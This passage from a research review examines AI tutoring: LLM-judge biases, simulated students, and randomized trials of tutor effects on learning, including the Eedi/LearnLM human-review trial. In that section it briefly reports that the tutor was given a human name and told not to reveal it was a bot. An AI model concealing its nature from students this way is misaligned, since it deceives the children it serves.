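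The researchers next gave the tutors a diagnosis, which was deliberately false in some dialogues. GPT-5-mini rated the tutoring successful 76.6% of the time with the true diagnosis, 80.8% with a false one and 78.5% with none. Chance could explain these differences. In another version, the researchers put the diagnosis first and instructed the tutor to address it directly. The success rate was then 81.7% with a true diagnosis and 82.1% with a false one. In this version, Llama-3.1-8B did 14 points worse with the false diagnosis, but the other four tutors did slightly better.

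The tutors may have ignored the diagnosis, or the simulated student may have recovered after any reasonable help. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The false diagnosis was also of the same broad type as the true one (factual, procedural or conceptual), so a tutor that followed it may still have said something useful. The experiment therefore doesn't show that diagnosis makes no difference to children.

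### What judges favour and what they miss

A judge may favour text from its own model family, as GPT-5.2 perhaps did in EduFrameTrap. MisconceptDialogue could have had a similar problem, since GPT-5-mini both played the student and judged it. GPT-5-mini was the most generous of the four judges, though the others were within 6 points. In *TutorCaseBench* (2026), Gemini models helped build the test and then graded it, so the researchers repeated the work with other models and got consistent results. Checks like these can reveal favouritism towards one company's models, but not a bias that all LLMs share.

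Length is a harder problem, because a reply that covers more can meet more criteria. In *TutorBench*, ChatGPT's study mode scored 46.9% and plain GPT-5 scored 55.3%. Study mode often explained only part of the answer and ended with a question, and even its complete replies were shorter and met fewer criteria. Some of its failures were real errors, such as calling a faulty solution solid. But *TutorBench* scores a single reply, so its scores don't reflect what a student might do with a good question. *MMTutorBench* (2025) scores brevity separately and has another score that penalizes full solutions, which at least makes the trade-off visible.

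There is less evidence on politeness. *TutorBench* awards points for tone and for responding to a student's feelings, so a warm response can score higher by design, whereas Abdulsalam and Aroyehun's human raters gave polite responses slightly lower scores. A developer who trains a tutor with a judge that scores warm responses higher should check that the tutor still tells students when they are wrong.

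Judges also miss things. Khan Academy's judge for mathematical errors misses 41% of the conversations that contain one and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If a share t of conversations really contain an error,

reported rate = 0.59t + 0.05(1 − t)

If the true rate t falls from 10% to 4%, the reported rate falls only from 10.4% to 7.2%, so a 60% reduction appears as a 31% reduction. Khan Academy corrects the results of its live experiments for its judges' known error rates.

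A flawed score does more damage when developers optimize for it. *The learner who does not learn* (2026) describes a case where raising a tutor's score for teaching quality made the tutoring worse. The fault that counted most against the tutor was monotony, which a judge can't detect when it rates one move at a time. For example, a tutor that asks "What do you think the next step is?" in every reply might get full marks each time.

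### How simulated students differ from real ones

*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared students simulated by LLMs with real ones. The LLMs predicted the student's next message in about 2,000 mathematics conversations between human tutors and middle school students on Eedi. Real messages averaged about 4 words, while GPT-4.1's averaged 11, even when it had a real conversation to imitate. When one tutor asked whether the student was happy to enter an answer, the student wrote "yes", while GPT-5 mini thanked the tutor and named the option it would enter. Models given written instructions also answered correctly more often than real students and went off topic less often.

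The simulated students were worst at reproducing real students' mistakes. When the real student had made an error, GPT-4.1 made the same one only 2% to 3% of the time, or 19% when given a summary of how that student behaved in the conversation. Training small models on real conversations made their messages much more lifelike, but the best of them still matched only 8% of errors. These figures matter for tutors that learn from simulated students, although perfect prediction is impossible because a student might make a different mistake on another day. The simplest instructions in this test, which led to matching errors 2% of the time, came almost unchanged from the study in which Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained a tutor.

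Simulated students also always log in and reply. The National Student Support Accelerator (2026), a Stanford programme, cites a study of AI-only tutoring in which 40% to 47% of students never logged in. Neagu and colleagues found that students in real chatbot conversations left for long periods and came back with questions about something else. Most of the standard test dialogues that the researchers compared with these conversations stick to one problem without a break.

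Simulations also leave out forgetting, since the simulated student can often still see the conversation when it takes the test. EduClaw-Bench is meant to account for the passage of time, and simulates 30 days of study with learners based on real performance data. According to Edtech Insiders' *New Tutoring Benchmarks Continue to Reveal Gaps in AI Models*, almost none of the systems tutored well throughout.

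### What simulation is good for

A simulated student can expose a tutor's faults even if it imitates real students poorly. If a tutor reveals the answer as soon as someone asks, or accepts a wrong answer after a little pressure, the fault is visible in the tutor's replies. SafeTutors and EduFrameTrap test for such faults, which developers can then fix before children use the tutor. Realism still affects how often the faults appear, because a cooperative simulated student may never make the demand that causes them.

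Simulated students allow tests that would be wrong to run on children. Lee, Woo and colleagues point out that nobody could responsibly give struggling students a tutor with a deliberately false diagnosis. Simulation also allows much tighter control, because the same simulated student, with the same misconception, can meet five tutors under six conditions, whereas one lesson changes how a child approaches the next. Researchers can also easily run thousands of dialogues, which makes rare failures easier to find.

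Scarlatos and colleagues suggest that new human tutors could also practise on simulated students. However, they warn that simulations may represent some groups of students badly, and that developers who rely on them too much could build worse tutors. They recommend thorough tests with real students before an AI tutor goes into wide use.

### Do benchmark scores predict learning?

No published study appears to have shown that tutors with higher benchmark scores teach students more in a classroom. To show this, researchers would have to score several tutors on a benchmark, randomly assign students to them, and check whether higher-scoring tutors produced more learning. The benchmarks' developers don't claim to have done this. Macina, Daheim and colleagues present *MathTutorBench* as a way to choose models for further study, not as a replacement for measuring learning. Lee, Woo and colleagues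 call a classroom study the essential next step.

*StudentBench* has most of the necessary data, although its participants studied for an admissions test outside the classroom. It measured learning, had experts compare the tutors' lesson plans and practice problems, and scored the conversations for six teaching moves. But its main results rank the tutors separately on each measure, and the rankings don't obviously match. Anthropic's models did well on all three teaching scores, while Gemini tutors produced four of the five largest average gains among the strongest quarter of students in the quantitative section.

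Chance makes such comparisons difficult. Learning gains in *StudentBench* had a standard deviation of about 16.4 percentage points, and there were roughly 150 sessions per AI tutor. The margin of error for a difference between two tutors is therefore about

1.96 × 16.4 × √(2/150) ≈ 3.7 points

AI tutoring as a whole beat no tutoring by only about 6 points, so one tutor could be considerably better than another without the study detecting it. Testing whether a benchmark ranks similar tutors correctly would take many more students.

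Khan Academy's live experiments suggest that a tutor's benchmark score may not match its effect on students. One change to Khanmigo cut the rate at which it gave away final answers by about 85%, according to an LLM judge. A benchmark that counted only given-away answers would have recorded this as a large improvement. But students' active engagement fell by about 18%, apparently because more of them kept asking for the answer, and success on the next problem, Khan Academy's main measure, did not change significantly.

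*The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026) considers students' behaviour alongside the usual ratings of an AI tutor's feedback. It uses 10,000 programming submissions to examine both GPT-4.1's ratings of the feedback and whether students used it in their next attempt and applied it correctly. This comes closer to measuring learning than rating the feedback alone, but a student who can follow advice to repair one program may still be unable to write the next one without help.

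## What trials show about learning

Students usually get more problems right while an AI tutor is helping them. They need to be tested without it to show whether they have learned anything, because scores with the tutor can rise while scores without it fall.

### Scores with the tutor and without it

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a trial with nearly a thousand mathematics students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised it, and then they took an exam without help. During practice, some students had an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some had a version restricted to hints, and the rest had only their textbook and notes.

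Practice scores were 48% higher with ordinary GPT-4 than without AI, and 127% higher with the restricted version. In the exam, however, students who had practised with ordinary GPT-4 scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. Students who had practised with the restricted version did about as well as those without AI.

The restrictions largely removed the harm, but although practice scores were more than twice as high, exam scores did not improve. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) suggests that students may have lost interest once they realized that the restricted tutor wouldn't give them answers. A loss of interest is hard to reconcile with such high practice scores. Perhaps the hints got students through problems that they still couldn't do alone.

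The lower exam scores are consistent with the worry that students come to depend on AI help. In the experiment by Liu, Christian and colleagues, adults who practised fractions with GPT-5 showed a similar loss. But participants in both experiments took the test soon after practising. Losing AI help may lower performance only temporarily, so these results are weak evidence of lasting dependence.

Free access to an AI tutor doesn't always harm learning. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, ran an experiment with 334 university students preparing for an exam that rewarded good results. One group had only textbook material, a second could use an AI tutor only after reading on their own, and a third could use it throughout. Access to the tutor raised test scores by an average of 0.23 standard deviations, and students with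 free access did significantly better than those who had to read first.

The different tasks may explain why this result is so unlike the one from Turkey. Students reading a chapter get the tutor's explanation in addition to the reading, while students solving a problem can use the chatbot's answer instead of solving it themselves.

The largest reported benefit comes from a Harvard physics course for life science majors. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller, Klales and colleagues, 2025) compared lessons with an AI tutor to lessons in which students worked actively in class with a human instructor. Each student had one lesson of each kind, in random order, so the researchers could compare the same students under both conditions. Students gained roughly twice as much from the AI lesson, as measured by a test immediately afterwards.

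Active learning is a demanding standard, since it usually works better than a lecture. The preprint, *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, reports that the trial included 194 students and that the two versions of each lesson covered identical material. But the researchers wrote instructions for every lesson so that the tutor would behave like an experienced instructor, according to Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024). The trial therefore tested carefully prepared AI lessons with strong students, and it doesn't show how much they remembered a week later.

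### Two school years with Khanmigo

The Tennessee trial by Oreopoulos and Low lasted much longer and involved very different students. Their schools had placed all of them in daily remedial sessions, in groups of about four to eight, because they were struggling in mathematics. Sessions were supposed to last 25 to 40 minutes, but schools cancelled or shortened many of them. Students in the grades assigned to Khan Academy and Khanmigo practised for about 30 minutes a week on average.

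On the district's regular mathematics test, those students gained 0.02 SD more than the comparison group in the first school year and 0.08 SD more in the second. The difference between the years could easily be due to chance. The combined estimate is 0.06 SD per school year, with a margin of error of about 0.07 SD, so it doesn't rule out zero on its own. In an analysis by term, which uses more of the data, the gain was 1.3 national percentile ranks per term, at the edge of statistical significance. Results from the state's test, which isn't linked to Khan Academy's placement system, will be a useful check.

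These averages include students who had left the remedial sessions because their scores had improved. In the second year, students in the assigned grades were in the sessions for 61% of their terms on average, so the implied effect of taking part all year is

0.084 / 0.61 ≈ 0.14 SD

This assumes that students gained nothing from the programme in the terms after they left. If they did gain something, 0.14 is too high. Intensive human tutoring has larger effects, between 0.2 and 0.4 SD a year, but costs several thousand dollars per student, compared with about $15 for the Khan Academy licence.

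The exercises alone could account for the whole gain. An hour of practice in Tennessee produced a gain of about 0.007 SD. Oreopoulos and Low cite an earlier study of Khan Academy without Khanmigo, which estimated gains of about 0.005 SD per hour on average and 0.009 SD in the classrooms where students turned practice into mastered skills most efficiently. A small benefit from AI could be hidden in that range, so Barshay goes slightly too far in reporting that the trial found no extra benefit.

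Students used the tutor so little that a large benefit is unlikely. In the second year, 96% of the students whose records the researchers could match sent Khanmigo at least one message. But the median student messaged it on only a third of practice days, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. The table shows what the messages contained.

| Message to Khanmigo | Share |
|---|---|
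| A number or short phrase in answer to its question | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| "idk", a request for the answer or another minimal reply | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated to the exercise | 9.3% |

One student asked for an essay about the history of pizza. Another wanted the answer because they had already got the problem wrong and saw no point in trying again. The short answers are harder to interpret. They may show minimal effort, but a tutor that keeps asking questions will naturally get a lot of them.

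Students who mastered more skills per week improved more on the test, but the number of conversations with Khanmigo was not associated with improvement once the researchers accounted for mastered skills. The researchers did not randomize how much students chatted, so this comparison can't rule out a benefit from good conversations, which were uncommon.

At the end of January 2026, Khan Academy made Khanmigo more prominent by having it open automatically shortly after an exercise page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it, either overall or after making mistakes.

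Low use also occurs outside mathematics. The 74's *Even With Human Help, Kids Need Motivation to Use AI Tutors* describes a trial that assigned 355 children in grades 1 to 5 to use an AI literacy tutor either alone or with a human tutor who encouraged them and fixed technical problems. Oreopoulos and Low report, from what appears to be the same trial, that the human support increased use but not achievement. Susanna Loeb, who heads Stanford's tutoring research centre, says in Stanford SCALE Initiative's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* that no solid research yet shows that AI tutoring can work at scale in the United States.

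### Help that starts after a mistake

Students who won't ask for help might still benefit from a tutor that offers it unasked. Oreopoulos and colleagues tested such a tutor in March 2026. More than 6,000 middle school students in the same Tennessee district spent one class period on NUMI, practice software the researchers had built for the study, and took a short test about a week later.

All students had the same videos and exercises. When students without AI made a mistake, the software displayed a worked solution. When students with AI made their first mistake, the tutor led them through the solution step by step. After later mistakes, it alternated between doing this and letting them review the solution. They could also ask for help getting started, in which case they chose between a correct first step and a tempting wrong one.

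The researchers also randomly assigned half the students to a mastery rule, which required them to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. Under this rule, someone who didn't understand a mistake would probably get stuck again. The other half could move on sooner. Every student in the AI group got the walkthrough, so the trial didn't compare compulsory help with optional help.

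Among students under the mastery rule, the AI tutor raised the chance of a correct answer on the attempt after a mistake by 8.5 percentage points. With the tutor, students needed about one fewer attempt to reach their next correct answer but took almost three minutes longer. The comparison is imperfect because the tutor also affected which students made mistakes.

A week later, 40.2% of the students with AI answered a question on the main practised topic correctly, compared with 37.0% of those without. There was no difference on a similar question about a topic they hadn't practised, which suggests that the gain came from the practice and not from a stronger group. Still, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 6.5% of the time. The standard deviation of a right-or-wrong question that 37% of students get right is √(0.37 × 0.63) ≈ 0.48, so the effect is roughly

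0.03 / 0.48 ≈ 0.06 SD

That is small, but among students with neither AI nor the mastery rule, practising the topic raised scores on such a question by only about 4 percentage points.

The tutor seemed to help only when combined with the mastery rule, which didn't help by itself. Among students without AI, the rule increased the share who answered three questions in a row correctly by 29 percentage points, but their scores a week later were no better. Software that reports a skill as mastered after a short run of correct answers may therefore overstate what the student has learned.

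### A gain in Sierra Leone and a loss in Maryland

Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, tested a Gemini tutor in Sierra Leone. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) reports that eight weeks of teacher-led use raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, which DeepMind equates to more than a year of typical progress. Stronger students gained the most.

The gain of 0.26 SD is slightly below the average effect of human tutoring, so the comparison with a year of progress overstates it, but it is still impressive for eight weeks. Oreopoulos and Low report another large effect from an earlier trial in Ghana, where Rori, a mathematics tutor that students reach through WhatsApp, raised growth in scores by about 0.36 SD across eleven schools that held two sessions a week. They also note that older practice software had its largest effects where it replaced especially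 weak teaching, which might help explain both results.

At a US university, the effect went the other way. Liu, Sweet, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in subjects ranging from English and mathematics to biology. For the autumn semester of 2025, they randomly chose 15 of the instructors to add the university's AI assistant to their courses. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, explains that the university was Maryland and that it had developed the assistant itself.

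Students in sections with the assistant earned final grades 0.37 SD lower than students in sections of the same course without it. A loss of that size would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. Participation on the course website fell by 0.90 SD. The estimated loss in grades was larger for students who were the first in their families to attend university. Liu, Sweet and colleagues suggest that the assistant may have replaced other learning activities.

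Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, calls the study important but questions the conclusion in that title. The design does leave room for doubt. The researchers randomized instructors, and instructors mark differently. Suppose that average grades in the same course vary between instructors with a standard deviation of 0.3 SD. With n instructors on each side, the margin of error from that variation alone would be

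1.96 × 0.3 × √(2/n)

For n = 15, the margin is about 0.21 SD, well below the reported loss of 0.37 SD. But that loss was estimated from comparisons within the same course. If only five instructors on each side taught courses with both kinds of section, the margin would be about 0.37 SD, as large as the loss. This calculation is only an illustration, but it shows why the result is less certain than it would be if the researchers had assigned each of the 2,379 students individually.

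Grades are also hard to interpret as a measure of learning when the instructors who award them know which students have AI, because they might set harder work or mark more strictly. The fall in participation is ambiguous too. A student who asks the assistant about a deadline no longer has to open the course website, which would reduce recorded participation without reducing study.

This result is a good reason not to assume that a tool can do little harm just because students can ignore it. Maryland's provost had asked for the study before offering the assistant to all 40,000 students. The trial covered many subjects, so it doesn't show how the assistant affected students in mathematics in particular.

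### AI tutors and human teachers

Ennion (2025) pointed out in *How can we … examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors* that researchers had paid much less attention to students' behaviour and psychological engagement than to risks such as misinformation. Ennion, a doctoral student at Cambridge's Faculty of Education, then led an experiment with students aged 16 to 18 at one school in England. The experiment randomly assigned each student to work with Khan Academy's AI tutor, a teacher in a one-to-one session, or a search engine with its AI features switched off. The students did two 20-minute rounds of difficult mathematics problems. Both the teachers and the AI tutor gave hints rather than answers.

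According to 东方财富网's *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the Xinhua news agency, students with a teacher solved the most problems, and their ratings of the task's difficulty fell the most between the rounds. Students with the AI tutor reported significantly more effort after the second round than those with a teacher. Afterwards, 19.2% of the AI group felt stressed, compared with 5.8% of the teacher group and 32% of the search group. The groups didn't differ significantly in their willingness to take on further hard problems.

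Those percentages match 10 of 52 students, 3 of 52 and 16 of 50, and the group sizes add up to the 154 questionnaires in the analysis. The gap in stress between the AI and teacher groups would then be seven students. Ennion thinks the AI tutor seemed to help students persist, while teachers were better at noticing confusion and frustration and adjusting to them. But the reported effort could also mean that students worked harder because the AI tutor's help was less useful. The reported scores come from the session, so they don't show who would have done better a week later.

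In the same week, on 1 December 2026, Cambridge University Press & Assessment published *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts*, which concludes that AI teaches mathematics quickly and mostly accurately but less effectively than one-to-one human tuition. Tes' *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (2026) adds that one AI tool struggled to give high-quality feedback, and that the researchers consider the evidence for AI tutors lacking even though the British government plans to provide them to disadvantaged students. The Press & Assessment study appears to be separate from Ennion's Cambridge experiment, because the organization presents it as its own research and the conclusions are about accuracy and feedback instead of effort and stress.

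Both studies compared the AI with a teacher working one-on-one with a student, which few schools can afford for everyone. They show that AI tutors are a poor reason to cancel human tutoring, but they can't establish whether a student who would otherwise have no tutor should use an AI tutor.

### What frequent users can't prove

The most encouraging figures on use come from Goblins, a mathematics practice website with an AI tutor that students can talk to. In the 2025–26 school year, a school district in Deer Valley, Arizona, introduced it to 6,000 middle school students, and teachers assigned the problems. The tutor could draw on a virtual whiteboard, speak through a cartoon of the student's teacher, and understand Spanish and six other languages.

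According to Barshay, students who solved at least two problems a week on Goblins scored 0.11 SD higher on the year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. Accelerate, the nonprofit that commissioned the study, equated this to about three extra months of learning. But students were not randomly assigned to use Goblins, so regular users may have scored higher because they were more motivated.

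The size of the effect is itself a reason for caution. Two problems a week add up to a little over 50 in a year, or about four hours of practice if each took five minutes. An effect of 0.11 SD would then be roughly 0.026 SD per hour, compared with 0.008 in the second year of the Khanmigo trial. It seems more likely that regular users of Goblins would have done better even without it than that Goblins is three times as effective per hour.

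Half the students reached two problems a week on Goblins, which is unusual for educational software. But only 6% used it for half an hour a week, a more common recommendation and close to the average practice time in Tennessee. The two programmes therefore look very different or quite similar, depending on whether use is measured in problems or minutes.

### Testing the explanations

The table lists the randomized trials that measured learning after students had used a tutor. The effects are on different scales, so a larger number doesn't always mean a larger benefit.

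| Trial | Students | Length of use | Test | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary GPT-4 | Turkish high school | Four sessions | Same session | Scores 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues, restricted GPT-4 | Turkish high school | Four sessions | Same session | About none |
| Kestin and colleagues | Harvard undergraduates | One lesson | Immediately afterwards | Gain roughly doubled |
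| Fischer and colleagues | University students | One study period | Exam after study | +0.23 SD |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues, with mastery rule | US middle schools | One class period | One week later | About +0.06 SD, uncertain |
| Oreopoulos and Low | US remedial sessions | Up to two school years | End of year | +0.06 SD per year |
| Google DeepMind | Schools in Sierra Leone | Eight weeks | After the programme | +0.26 SD |
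| Liu, Sweet and colleagues | US undergraduates | One semester | Final grades | −0.37 SD |

The choice of comparison group explains part of the variation. Fischer and colleagues compared the tutor with reading alone and found a clear gain, while the NUMI trial compared its tutor with software that already displayed worked solutions and found very little gain. In Ennion's experiment the alternative was a teacher's full attention, and the AI tutor did worse. The Harvard trial doesn't fit this pattern, because its students gained most even though the alternative, a class, was strong. But a class has to move at one pace, while an AI tutor or a private teacher can wait for the student. The comparison group also doesn't explain the loss in Maryland, where the other sections took the same courses without the assistant.

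The effect of teacher involvement is harder to assess. Teachers led the use of the tutor in Sierra Leone and chose the problems in Arizona, and both programmes reported good results. A teacher or specialist also supervised the Khanmigo sessions, but those students ignored the tutor even though they practised regularly. Researchers did randomize human support in the literacy trial, and it increased use but not achievement. Adult support can apparently get students to open the software, but it may not get them to think about the hints. To settle the question for mathematics, researchers would have to give two groups the same tutor and vary only what the teacher does.

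Which activities are compulsory also matters. The Khanmigo trial required practice time but left conversation optional, and students mostly skipped the conversation. NUMI started its walkthrough after a student made a mistake, and its mastery rule gave students a reason to pay attention to it. That combination looks promising, but the delayed gain was small and uncertain. Fischer and colleagues' result suggests that stricter requirements aren't always better, since students who had to read alone before asking questions learned less than those who could ask at any time.

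Gains also look smaller when the test comes later. The Harvard test came immediately after the lesson, and its effect was much larger than the yearly effect in the Khanmigo trial, but those trials differ in so many other ways that delay can't explain the whole difference. The NUMI trial allows a closer comparison because the software and students were the same. The advantage was 8.5 percentage points on the next attempt after a mistake and about 3 points a week later, though the first figure covers only students who had just made a mistake. The loss in Turkey appeared without any delay, so immediate tests don't always favor the tutor.

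How much students gain may depend on what they already know. Stronger students gained most in Sierra Leone, and first-generation students lost most in Maryland. Oreopoulos and Low cite evidence that weaker students also learn less from an hour on Khan Academy. A student needs some understanding of a topic to ask a useful question or follow a hint, so a tutor that waits for questions could widen the gap between strong and weak students. But in the Khanmigo trial, the effects didn't differ detectably by earlier scores or background. All those students were in remedial mathematics, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out only large differences.

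Low use explains the weak Khanmigo result better than the other explanations do. At Harvard the tutor delivered the lesson, so students had to use it to learn the material, while students in Tennessee could complete a whole exercise without Khanmigo. More use doesn't always help, though, since ordinary GPT-4 lowered exam scores in Turkey.

The effect of using a tutor may depend on what it replaces, which would help explain the differences between these results. At Harvard, the tutor replaced class time with individual work on the same material. In Turkey, ordinary GPT-4 could replace the student's own attempt at the problem. In Maryland, the assistant may have replaced part of the course, although the study can't establish that. This explanation came after the results, so it needs its own test. A trial could give all students the same tutor, randomly assign some to attempt each problem before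 opening the tutor, and record students' own working and their scores some weeks later.

### Physics and tutor errors

Very little of this evidence concerns physics. The trials in the table with known numbers of participants involved more than 12,000 students, but the only one devoted to physics had 194, who each used the tutor for one lesson. In a mechanics course in Texas, students who used the aiPlato homework tutor a lot scored about 0.8 SD higher on the final exam than those who used it little, after the researchers accounted for earlier performance. As with Goblins, the students chose how much to use the tutor, and a difference that large between keen and reluctant users is probably not all due to the software.

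Results from mathematics may not carry over to physics. A student practising fractions can often check an answer by calculation, but a physics student may get every calculation right and still believe that a ball has no acceleration at the top of its flight. A physics trial would need to test for such beliefs weeks after the tutoring. It would also need to include problems with diagrams, because cheaper models are most likely to misread those.

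The trials also reveal little about how much a tutor's mistakes harm learning. The Harvard tutor and Khanmigo had prewritten solutions, so they probably made fewer errors than a general chatbot would. And an average effect can easily hide harm to a few students. If a tutor misled 5% of its students badly enough to lower each one's score by 0.2 SD, the average would fall by only

0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 SD

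The margin of error in the Khanmigo trial was about seven times the size of the loss. Since the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of students, a similar trial would need roughly 50 times as many students to detect the loss.

Randomizing the tutor's accuracy directly would be more efficient. Li and colleagues came close to this by planting errors in a statistics chatbot, but participants still had the chatbot while they solved the problems. Longer trials can also isolate one feature of a tutor. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Personalized AI Tutors Can Help Students Learn* describes a five-month programming course at ten high schools in Taipei, where every student had the same chatbot and materials and researchers randomized only how the software chose the order of the problems. A similar trial could vary accuracy without planting mistakes, by giving half the students a tutor whose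 solutions pass through an extra check and the other half the ordinary version. If the researchers also logged which students had received wrong explanations, they could test those students on the same ideas a month later.

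## Human review and official safety standards

A school that doesn't trust an AI tutor on its own can have the AI draft every message for a human tutor to approve, edit or replace before the student sees it. Alternatively, the human tutor can talk to the student directly and ask the AI for suggestions. In the first arrangement, a tired or rushed tutor may approve drafts without reading them closely, so the student gets whatever the AI wrote. In the second, a tutor who ignores the suggestions still gives an ordinary human lesson.

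### Approving every message

Google and Eedi tested human approval of AI tutor messages in five UK secondary schools over seven weeks in May and June 2025. The study, reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, involved 165 students aged 13 to 15. When they got a multiple-choice question wrong, 91 of them received a written hint about the likely misconception. The other 74 entered a chat, which was randomly assigned each time to a human tutor working alone or one reviewing drafts from LearnLM. Seventeen qualified teachers filled both roles.

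The tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's drafts unchanged. The share is 76.4% if it includes drafts in which they changed only one or two characters, usually to delete an emoji. The most common reason for an edit was pace (44.3% of edits), as LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after a student had found the answer and wanted to leave. Another 33.6% of edits made a message clearer or better suited to the conversation, and 19.5% changed its tone.

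The table shows how often students answered correctly afterwards, adjusted for their earlier performance.

| Question | Written hint | Human tutor alone | LearnLM with a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question again | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any remaining question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Reviewed LearnLM sessions did at least as well as human tutoring on all three measures. The last row is the most interesting because it covers a question from the next unit, which is on a new topic. LearnLM's advantage there was 5.5 percentage points, but the plausible range runs from −1.4 to +12.4, with an estimated 93.6% probability of any real advantage. Students also answered that question on the same day as the chat, so the trial provides little evidence about what they remembered later.

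The true advantage could be larger than 5.5 points. Three of the five tutors interviewed said LearnLM's drafts had taught them something about teaching. If they applied this when tutoring alone, the human-only sessions would have improved too.

### Five errors in 3,617 drafts

The reported error rate is 5 in 3,617, or 0.14%, which the researchers round to 0.1%. None of the five errors was a faulty explanation. One draft asked a student to justify 2 as the highest common factor of 6 and 9, and the tutor changed the 2 to 3. Three others got the conversation wrong, for example by telling a student who had chosen "impossible" that they had chosen "certain". The fifth contained a stray Chinese word for "triangle".

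If errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a session with 40 AI messages is

1 − (1 − 0.0014)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.05

or about 5%. A typical session in the trial had only about eight turns, which brings the chance down to 1%. Five errors are also too few for a precise estimate. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04% to 0.32%, which would put the risk in a 40-message session between 2% and 12%.

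A bigger problem is that the error rate is calculated from all 3,617 drafts, but after the trial tutors searched for errors only in the 926 that they had edited or rewritten. The search would therefore have missed any error that a tutor had approved without noticing. If the tutors caught only half of the errors during the trial, the true rate would be 0.28%, and five errors would have reached students. The researchers could check this by asking other teachers to read the approved drafts.

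### Why the results don't cover LearnLM alone

No student in this trial used LearnLM on its own. The trial therefore can't support the conclusion in *Research Notes*, a summary from Stanford's SCALE Initiative, that AI can be a reliable teaching tool "on its own".

Human tutors approved 74.4% of the AI's drafts without edits, but a session contains several drafts. If edits were spread evenly and independently, about 9% of eight-draft sessions (0.744⁸) would have had none. Edits probably cluster in difficult conversations, which would make the actual share higher, but many students in the LearnLM group must still have had a conversation that a human tutor had partly rewritten.

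Those edits also affected later drafts. When a tutor cut short a line of questioning, the student replied to the tutor's version, and LearnLM wrote its next draft from that reply. The 0.14% figure therefore comes from conversations that tutors were correcting as they went. Without a reviewer, a misquoted answer could confuse the student, and LearnLM would then have to work from the student's confused reply.

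Students might also behave differently, and put up with fewer questions, if they knew that no teacher was reading their chats. In the trials of unsupervised tutors, students readily ignored chatbots. Eedi, however, gave LearnLM a human name and instructed it not to reveal that it was a bot. Eedi's students knew from the consent process that their tutors might use AI, but they couldn't tell which chats involved it.

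### A larger trial, also with reviewers

Eedi and Google DeepMind began a second trial in spring 2026. Eedi's *Launched* gives its size as 1,525 students in 10 UK secondary schools over 12 weeks. Each student stays in one of four groups throughout:

- practice questions and recorded videos
- an AI tutor that receives the current question and the likely misconception
- the same AI tutor with added information about the student
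- a human tutor working without AI

This design corrects several weaknesses of the first trial. Because students no longer switch between human and AI sessions, the effects of each kind of tutoring can build up separately. The main outcome is an independent test, STAR Maths, which students take before and after the tutoring. Comparing the two AI groups may also show whether a tutor teaches better when it has information about a student's past mistakes.

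But a person reviews every AI message in both of those groups, so this trial can't establish the safety of an unsupervised tutor either. It may also miss small effects. With the 1,200 students assumed in the registered plan, Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), the trial would have a 59% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between the AI groups. It would be less likely to detect a difference of that size between human and AI tutoring, because the human-tutor group was to have only 225 students, compared with 375 in each AI group.

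Eedi promised results for summer 2026 but doesn't appear to have published them by early December. It has also announced a year-long trial in two US school districts to measure the tutor's cost as well as its effect (*Announcing the first US RCT of our constrained AI Tutor with Accelerate*, 2026).

### What a reviewer costs and misses

Reviewing drafts saves less time than one might expect. After the first trial, the researchers ran an informal simulation in which six tutors played students and six worked as usual. New chats opened every minute until the working tutor pressed a help button or left a student waiting for more than a minute.

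| | Tutor alone | Tutor reviewing LearnLM |
|---|---|---|
| Average session | 3.9 minutes | 5.1 minutes |
| Simultaneous sessions | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Estimated sessions per hour | 35.4 | 41.2 |
| Estimated cost per session | £0.997 | £0.861 |

The saving is about 14%, and it may be smaller, because the hourly figures assume that a tutor can work all day at the load that made these tutors stop. Nearly all of the estimated cost is the tutor's pay, since LearnLM's computing costs only about £0.0037 per session. Removing the reviewer would save a company more than 99% of that estimated cost, which gives companies a strong reason to treat review as temporary.

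A reviewer handling 41 sessions an hour, with eight drafts per session, would have to check about 330 drafts an hour, or one every 11 seconds. With one known factual error per 723 drafts, the reviewer would encounter an error about every two hours. A person who has just approved several hundred sound, fluent drafts will probably read the next one less carefully.

The trial didn't measure how often this happened. Wrong AI labels often misled the tutors in *AI Knows Best?*, so reviewers may well miss errors too, although labelling differs from reviewing messages. Researchers could easily test this directly by planting wrong drafts among the real ones, counting how many the tutors caught, and stopping the rest before they reached a student.

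### Advising the tutor

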